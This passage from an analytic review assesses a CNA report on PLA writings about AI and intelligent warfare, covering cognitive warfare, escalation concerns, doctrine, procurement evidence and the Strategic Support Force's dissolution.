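Cognitive warfare (*renzhi zhan*) exploits weaknesses in both data and people. Pollpeter and Kerrigan define it as influencing what an enemy perceives and report that some writers consider it the most important part of intelligent warfare. If wars are contests between people over political aims, changing people's minds may achieve more than destroying their machines.

The term covers very different activities. One is propaganda aimed at soldiers and the public, including fabricated sounds and images and immersive virtual reality. Another is falsifying or withholding data so that enemy commanders misjudge the situation and react slowly. A third is tampering with the software of C2 systems or taking control of enemy equipment through cyber and electronic warfare, which depends little on what the enemy believes.

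Dong Jianmin's example of cognitive warfare is the defense of a Russian air base in Syria, where Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of 13 attacking drones. Dong dates the attack to December 2017, although Russia's defense ministry reported an attack with these numbers in January 2018. He calls the Russian response the prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", but the Russians interfered with the drones' electronics and didn't affect anyone's thinking. Counting this as cognitive warfare would mean counting much ordinary jamming too.

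American writers often use the term more narrowly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) connects it with the PLA's older "Three Warfares" of psychology, public opinion and law. The commentary also recommends that the United States plant false indicators in open sources to mislead Chinese models, a tactic very close to the data falsification that the Chinese writers describe.

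Some Chinese writers go much further, describing technologies that read an enemy commander's intentions or use electroencephalograms (EEGs) to "inject" thoughts into a brain. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and cannot insert thoughts. Lu Shaode asserted that the US military used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make a large number of Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia has a "zombie gun" that controls people's behavior. Lu cites only unnamed media reports. These unsupported claims are evidence of what some Chinese outlets were willing to print, but they don't show that any such weapon exists.

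The more sober claims also have sourcing problems. In note 73, Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite a PLA Daily article by Zhu Xueling and Zeng Huafeng for the idea that cognitive warfare can win without fighting by sapping an enemy's morale. The article is dated 17 October 2017, one day before their sample starts. Starting the sample a day earlier would do little harm, but they also include the idea among the conclusions in their executive summary, which they present as based on the 52 articles.

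Note 76 matters more because it supports the passage on falsifying, blocking and manipulating data but cites only the two *China Military Science* articles from 2014 and 2017, which lie outside the sample. Both titles are about cyberspace. They may show that PLA writers already wanted to corrupt an enemy's data, but they are poor evidence of how the debate on intelligent warfare developed after Xi's speech. Note 75, on influencing an enemy's thinking and analyzing its behavior in real time, cites the same two articles and two from the sample. Chong's 2019 article supports the list of methods, from fabricated images to tampering with C2 software, so the broader idea does not depend on the older works.

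### What the writers say about escalation

Pollpeter and Kerrigan say they found no discussion in Chinese writings of how a first strike could lead to escalation. It would be alarming if military writers praised the first strike without considering how the enemy would respond.

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), Ryan Fedasiuk's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. These experts believed that AI would undermine strategic stability, which usually means that rivals have no incentive to escalate to nuclear war or enter an arms race. They most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They worried especially that American advances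 would overwhelm China's air defenses, expose its command systems or leave China less time to respond to an attack.

The two studies cover largely the same years but different kinds of publication. Specialists write journal articles for one another, while PLA Daily is written for the whole force and may be less able to publish doubts about whether China could control a war. The studies also address different questions, since an engineer can warn that AI makes miscalculation more likely without discussing what would follow a Chinese first strike. The finding may therefore be correct for the 52 articles, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan went too far in extending it to "PRC writings" in general.

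On 20 July 2021, after the sample ended but before the CNA report came out, PLA Daily broke its silence with an article on AI and strategic stability. Its authors warned, according to Richter's Jamestown Foundation article, that drone swarms could break through layered air defenses and launch preemptive strikes against the forces, command systems and early-warning systems needed for nuclear retaliation.

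Later surveys of journals found similar concerns. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 articles. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites expected emerging technologies to harm strategic stability, with more preemptive strikes and escalation that is harder to control. Bresnick contrasted their fears with China's official crisis theory, which holds that China can control escalation and even gain from it, and saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its guidance. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that Chinese analysts still worry about shorter decision times and about cyber manipulation that could lead to preemptive nuclear use. They add that neither side can easily predict what the other's opaque AI will do in a crisis.

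By November 2026, Sheng, Liang and Song had warned in general terms in PLA Daily that highly autonomous offensive weapons may lower the threshold for conflict, increase the risk of misjudgment and damage strategic stability. They said the lack of international rules makes this worse, and called for red lines that all countries accept.

They did not say whether the PLA's own weapons would have these effects. In much of this literature, escalation starts with an American advance, a cyberattack or a machine's error. These warnings would do little to help a planner predict how Washington would respond to a Chinese first strike with autonomous weapons.

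## How US assessments have used the report, and how its findings have held up

Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected the PLA to adopt AI and autonomous weapons before it had settled how to fight with them, because the weapons offer clear military benefits, Xi has told the PLA to develop them, and other militaries are doing the same. They therefore advised the US military to start preparing for a PLA that AI has made more effective, to use more AI and autonomy itself, and to work out how to defend those systems from attack. They also thought talks with China about rules for military AI could improve US security.

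The advice on defense follows most directly from the articles. Chinese writers treat an enemy's data, algorithms and computers as targets, so each AI system the US military adopts gives the PLA something new to attack. If protection lags behind adoption, AI could leave the US military more exposed. Pollpeter and Kerrigan give this advice in only a few sentences and do not say which systems to protect first, or how.

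"The PLA and Intelligent Warfare" had some grounds for recommending talks. In PLA Daily in 2019, Yuan Yi urged a major power to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. In December 2020, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, co-wrote an article calling for official negotiations between the United States and China. Neither Yuan's column nor Fu's article committed the Chinese government, whose position at the United Nations was much narrower. Biden and Xi later affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks, according to the US account of their November 2023 meeting.

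### The "five incapables"

The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found several articles arguing that AI could help the PLA catch up with or overtake the US military in technology, but none that proposed using it to fix these failings.

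The omission is odd, because the list covers much of what the majority thought only people could do. Writers who wanted humans in command said people could analyze opposing forces, predict the enemy's actions and exploit opportunities as they arise. An army that doubts its officers can do these things has a weaker case for relying on them and a good reason to want software that drafts plans and points out dangers. But an officer who cannot judge a situation may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. That would be a sound reason to leave the idea alone, though nothing in the CNA report indicates that the writers considered it.

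By 2026, the idea of using AI to make up for commanders' shortcomings was still mostly a forecast by outsiders. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), names it as a possible future use to watch closely. The study also reports that PLA writers worry that military decision-makers lack AI literacy, which would make it harder to use AI this way. Zhang and Meng came closer to the idea in November 2026, when they proposed giving every commander borrowed experience. Officers with little experience would gain the most from this but would also be the least able to notice when it misled them.

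### Who has used the report

The clearest use of the report in a US government setting is a single footnote in February 2024 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The witness was Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes 2024), cites the CNA report for the meaning of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, although the report had found no agreement on how to define intelligent warfare. Stokes also defines intelligentization more broadly than the report does, including quantum computing, big data and other emerging technologies as well as AI.

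Stokes's recommendations resemble CNA's. He wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of military AI, protect its algorithms and data from Chinese espionage, and talk to Beijing with modest expectations. He went further than CNA in urging limits on China's progress and more intelligence work on what the PLA can do. He did not cite Pollpeter and Kerrigan for these recommendations, and an American analyst could easily have reached the same advice without their report.

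Pollpeter had also appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission ten months earlier, at its *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). His statement covers space and missiles and does not cite the CNA report. He suggested that the range of each side's weapons, and the sensors and networks that find targets for them, could decide future wars at sea. He also warned that a war with China could use up thousands of precision weapons in its first weeks.

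The commission's 2024 annual report treats AI mainly as an industrial contest. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* compares the two countries' chips, software and state funding, and concludes that the United States leads in most of the building blocks of AI. The CNA report has little on these subjects beyond Chinese military writers' general belief that computing power matters.

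Pentagon reports use much of the same vocabulary as CNA. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) recorded Chinese investment during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and "information campaigns". CNA's report discusses all of these, but that does not show that the Pentagon learned of them from CNA, since both organizations read the PLA's publications and translate the same Chinese terms. The only influence that can be documented is the Pentagon's on CNA, since Pollpeter and Kerrigan rely on the Pentagon's 2020 report, including for the duties of the Strategic Support Force.

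### Newspapers and purchase records

The report's value depends partly on how much can be learned from military newspapers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan use them as a guide to what the PLA is considering, but skeptics answer that they show aspiration, and that purchases and exercises are better evidence of what the PLA will be able to do. In 2020, CSET made a related criticism of studies of leaders' speeches and official plans, calling those sources poor indicators of AI development in practice. Its alternative was specialist journals, which are another source of evidence besides newspapers and contracts.

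| Study | Material | Period | Best evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles, mostly from military newspapers | October 2017 to December 2020 | Ideas in circulation |
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles | 2020 to 2022 | Obstacles that experts saw |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles | 2023 | What the PLA told its own force |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, from 16 journals linked to the PLA | January 2024 to July 2025 | Directions of research |
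| CSET, first contract study | 343 equipment contracts | 2020 | What the PLA agreed to buy |
| CSET, later contract study | 2,857 contract notices | 2023 and 2024 | What the PLA agreed to buy, and from whom |

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, uses the source material closest to CNA's. It draws on about seven times as many articles as CNA did, all from a single year of PLA Daily. The larger sample gives a firmer picture of what the newspaper prints, but it cannot show whether the technology works. It also cannot show that interest has grown since CNA's survey, because a broader search would find more articles even if the newspaper printed no more of them.

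Wang and colleagues found a narrower and more practical literature than CNA had. Its main subject is the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Writers in the journals want AI to connect those steps, combine information from different domains, help unmanned systems work together, and move and process data faster. Official PLA media also often cover logistics, including warehouses, maintenance and deliveries to the front.

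Part of this shift comes from the choice of sources, since an engineering journal prints more engineering than a newspaper does. But PLA Daily also ran one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains during the same period, some by people serving in operational units, including an air defense brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. The subject had evidently spread beyond the academies. The newspaper's tone had not become much more sober, though, and a major general from Henan province wrote there of "instant kills".

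At least one name, Fu Wanjuan, appears in both surveys. CNA's sample includes a 2020 article that Fu co-wrote about what intelligent warfare would leave unchanged. By 2025 a professor of that name at the National University of Defense Technology, very probably the same person, was writing that the PLA's strategy was meant to create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

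Wang and colleagues also found that the PLA literature paid little attention to escalation, AI that acts outside human control, or political instability. This gives some support to CNA's disputed finding on escalation, at least for publications close to the PLA. CSET's surveys, which found more concern, included work by civilian academics. Writers in the later literature are more open about technical weaknesses, including scarce data, inadequate algorithms, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons" in which a commander sees only what the system selects.

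Wang and colleagues accept that journals may not represent what the PLA does, and they added publicly reported cases of PLA units using AI. Contracts go a step further, because somebody has agreed to pay. In October 2021, the month in which CNA published its report, Ryan Fedasiuk and two CSET colleagues published a study of 343 equipment contracts related to AI. Stokes relied on it for his account of what the PLA was buying, and listed its seven areas:

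- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automated target recognition

The list supports one important prediction by the Chinese military writers CNA studied, that AI would enter every part of military activity. It also helps separate their realistic ideas from their far-fetched ones, since no category covers reading an enemy commander's mind. But it cannot settle the argument over human command, because a contract for a command system falls in the same category whether the software sorts reports for a general or chooses targets without one.

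CSET researchers have since examined 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies remained the leading suppliers, but civilian universities and younger private firms also won many contracts. The PLA has gone well beyond discussing theory in newspapers, but buying from so many suppliers may make it harder to get its systems to work together. AMS writers already complained about this problem in 2019, when they wanted common data formats.

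CSET has also studied the PLA's requests for proposals, in which units describe what they want suppliers to build. These requests show needs earlier than contracts do, but a request may not attract a suitable bid, and a supplier that wins a contract may deliver something that does not work. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public. Purchase records show the PLA's priorities better than newspapers do, but they can overstate or understate what it has in service.

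Evidence of working systems was still sparse when Stokes testified in early 2024. He noted a news report of the PLA testing AI for artillery targeting in April 2023, and the development of the FH-97A, an unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside crewed ones. He judged that none of the PLA's lethal weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. CNA's forecast that the PLA would adopt AI before settling the theory has held up well for research and spending, but it is much harder to tell from public sources whether it has held up for combat units.

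### Whether the PLA has an official doctrine

Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred from the disagreements in their sample that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare. They thought it would need one before it could develop a doctrine for using AI. A month earlier, Bassler and Noon (2021) had similarly written in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition, "let alone a formal plan". Academic writing on Chinese defense AI still repeated CNA's finding in 2024.

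The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, treats intelligentization as something all the services must develop. It is usually cited as evidence that the doctrine is settled, but a military can require its services to build intelligent forces before it decides how commanders should use them. For example, a navy can order autonomous submarines without having decided who may authorize them to fire.

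Some of the dispute comes from the word "official". Bresnick cites the 2019 defense white paper as an example of official guidance that reflects the leadership's growing interest. The white paper and the textbook show that the PLA's leaders had committed to AI by 2020. Pollpeter and Kerrigan never denied this, and their finding concerned how the PLA understood the kind of war that AI would bring.

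A more serious challenge comes from "multidomain precision warfare", a concept the Pentagon described in its 2022 report. As Stokes explains, the PLA would attack the links that hold US forces together, such as satellite communications and supply systems, instead of fighting ship against ship. AI is critical because finding those weak points during a war requires processing far more information than people can handle in time.

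The PLA had therefore included AI in an operational concept while its writers were still debating what intelligent warfare was. This suggests that Pollpeter and Kerrigan were wrong about the order of events. A military can decide how to use a particular technology before it agrees on a theory of a new age of war, and the PLA seems to have done so. China's 2020 plan also supports this reading, since it called for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to advance together by 2027 rather than one after another.

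The larger theory still looks unsettled. In November 2026 PLA Daily was printing conflicting articles about what a commander would contribute, and Sheng, Liang and Song presented their three stages without citing any official scheme. Public sources could be misleading, because the PLA keeps its operational regulations secret. The Central Military Commission issued a trial outline for joint operations in November 2020 but did not publish the text. CNA's finding is safest when narrowed to the claim that the PLA has published no agreed account of intelligent warfare, since the contents of its commanders' classified manuals are unknown.

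### The Strategic Support Force

Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected that the PLA's Strategic Support Force would probably gain a greater role if the PLA put more emphasis on cognitive warfare, because the force handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. This was a reasonable forecast in 2021. The commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) still placed the force at the forefront of China's strategic cyber activity, and Stokes told the commission in February 2024 that the force appeared to control most of the PLA's resources for developing AI.

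Eleven weeks after Stokes testified, the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force. The Aerospace Force took over its work in space, the Cyberspace Force took over its cyber operations, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the PLA's networks. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission.

The forecast was wrong about the organization but did better on its work, since the space and cyber units now report directly to the top of the PLA instead of through a shared headquarters. The reorganization provides little evidence about cognitive warfare, though. An operation that combines hacking, jamming and propaganda would be easier to run from one headquarters than from several, so a PLA that cared mainly about such operations might well have kept the old force together. The creation of a separate force for networks fits better with the demand for shared data and reliable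 connections, a more ordinary part of the CNA survey.

Splitting up the Strategic Support Force may also have removed an obstacle to the spread of AI. Stokes had worried that the force would be reluctant to share what it built, and that the other services would resist depending on it. A force whose main task is to run networks for all the services has less reason to withhold them. But the AI resources Stokes described may now be divided among three successors, each with its own budget and commander to protect.
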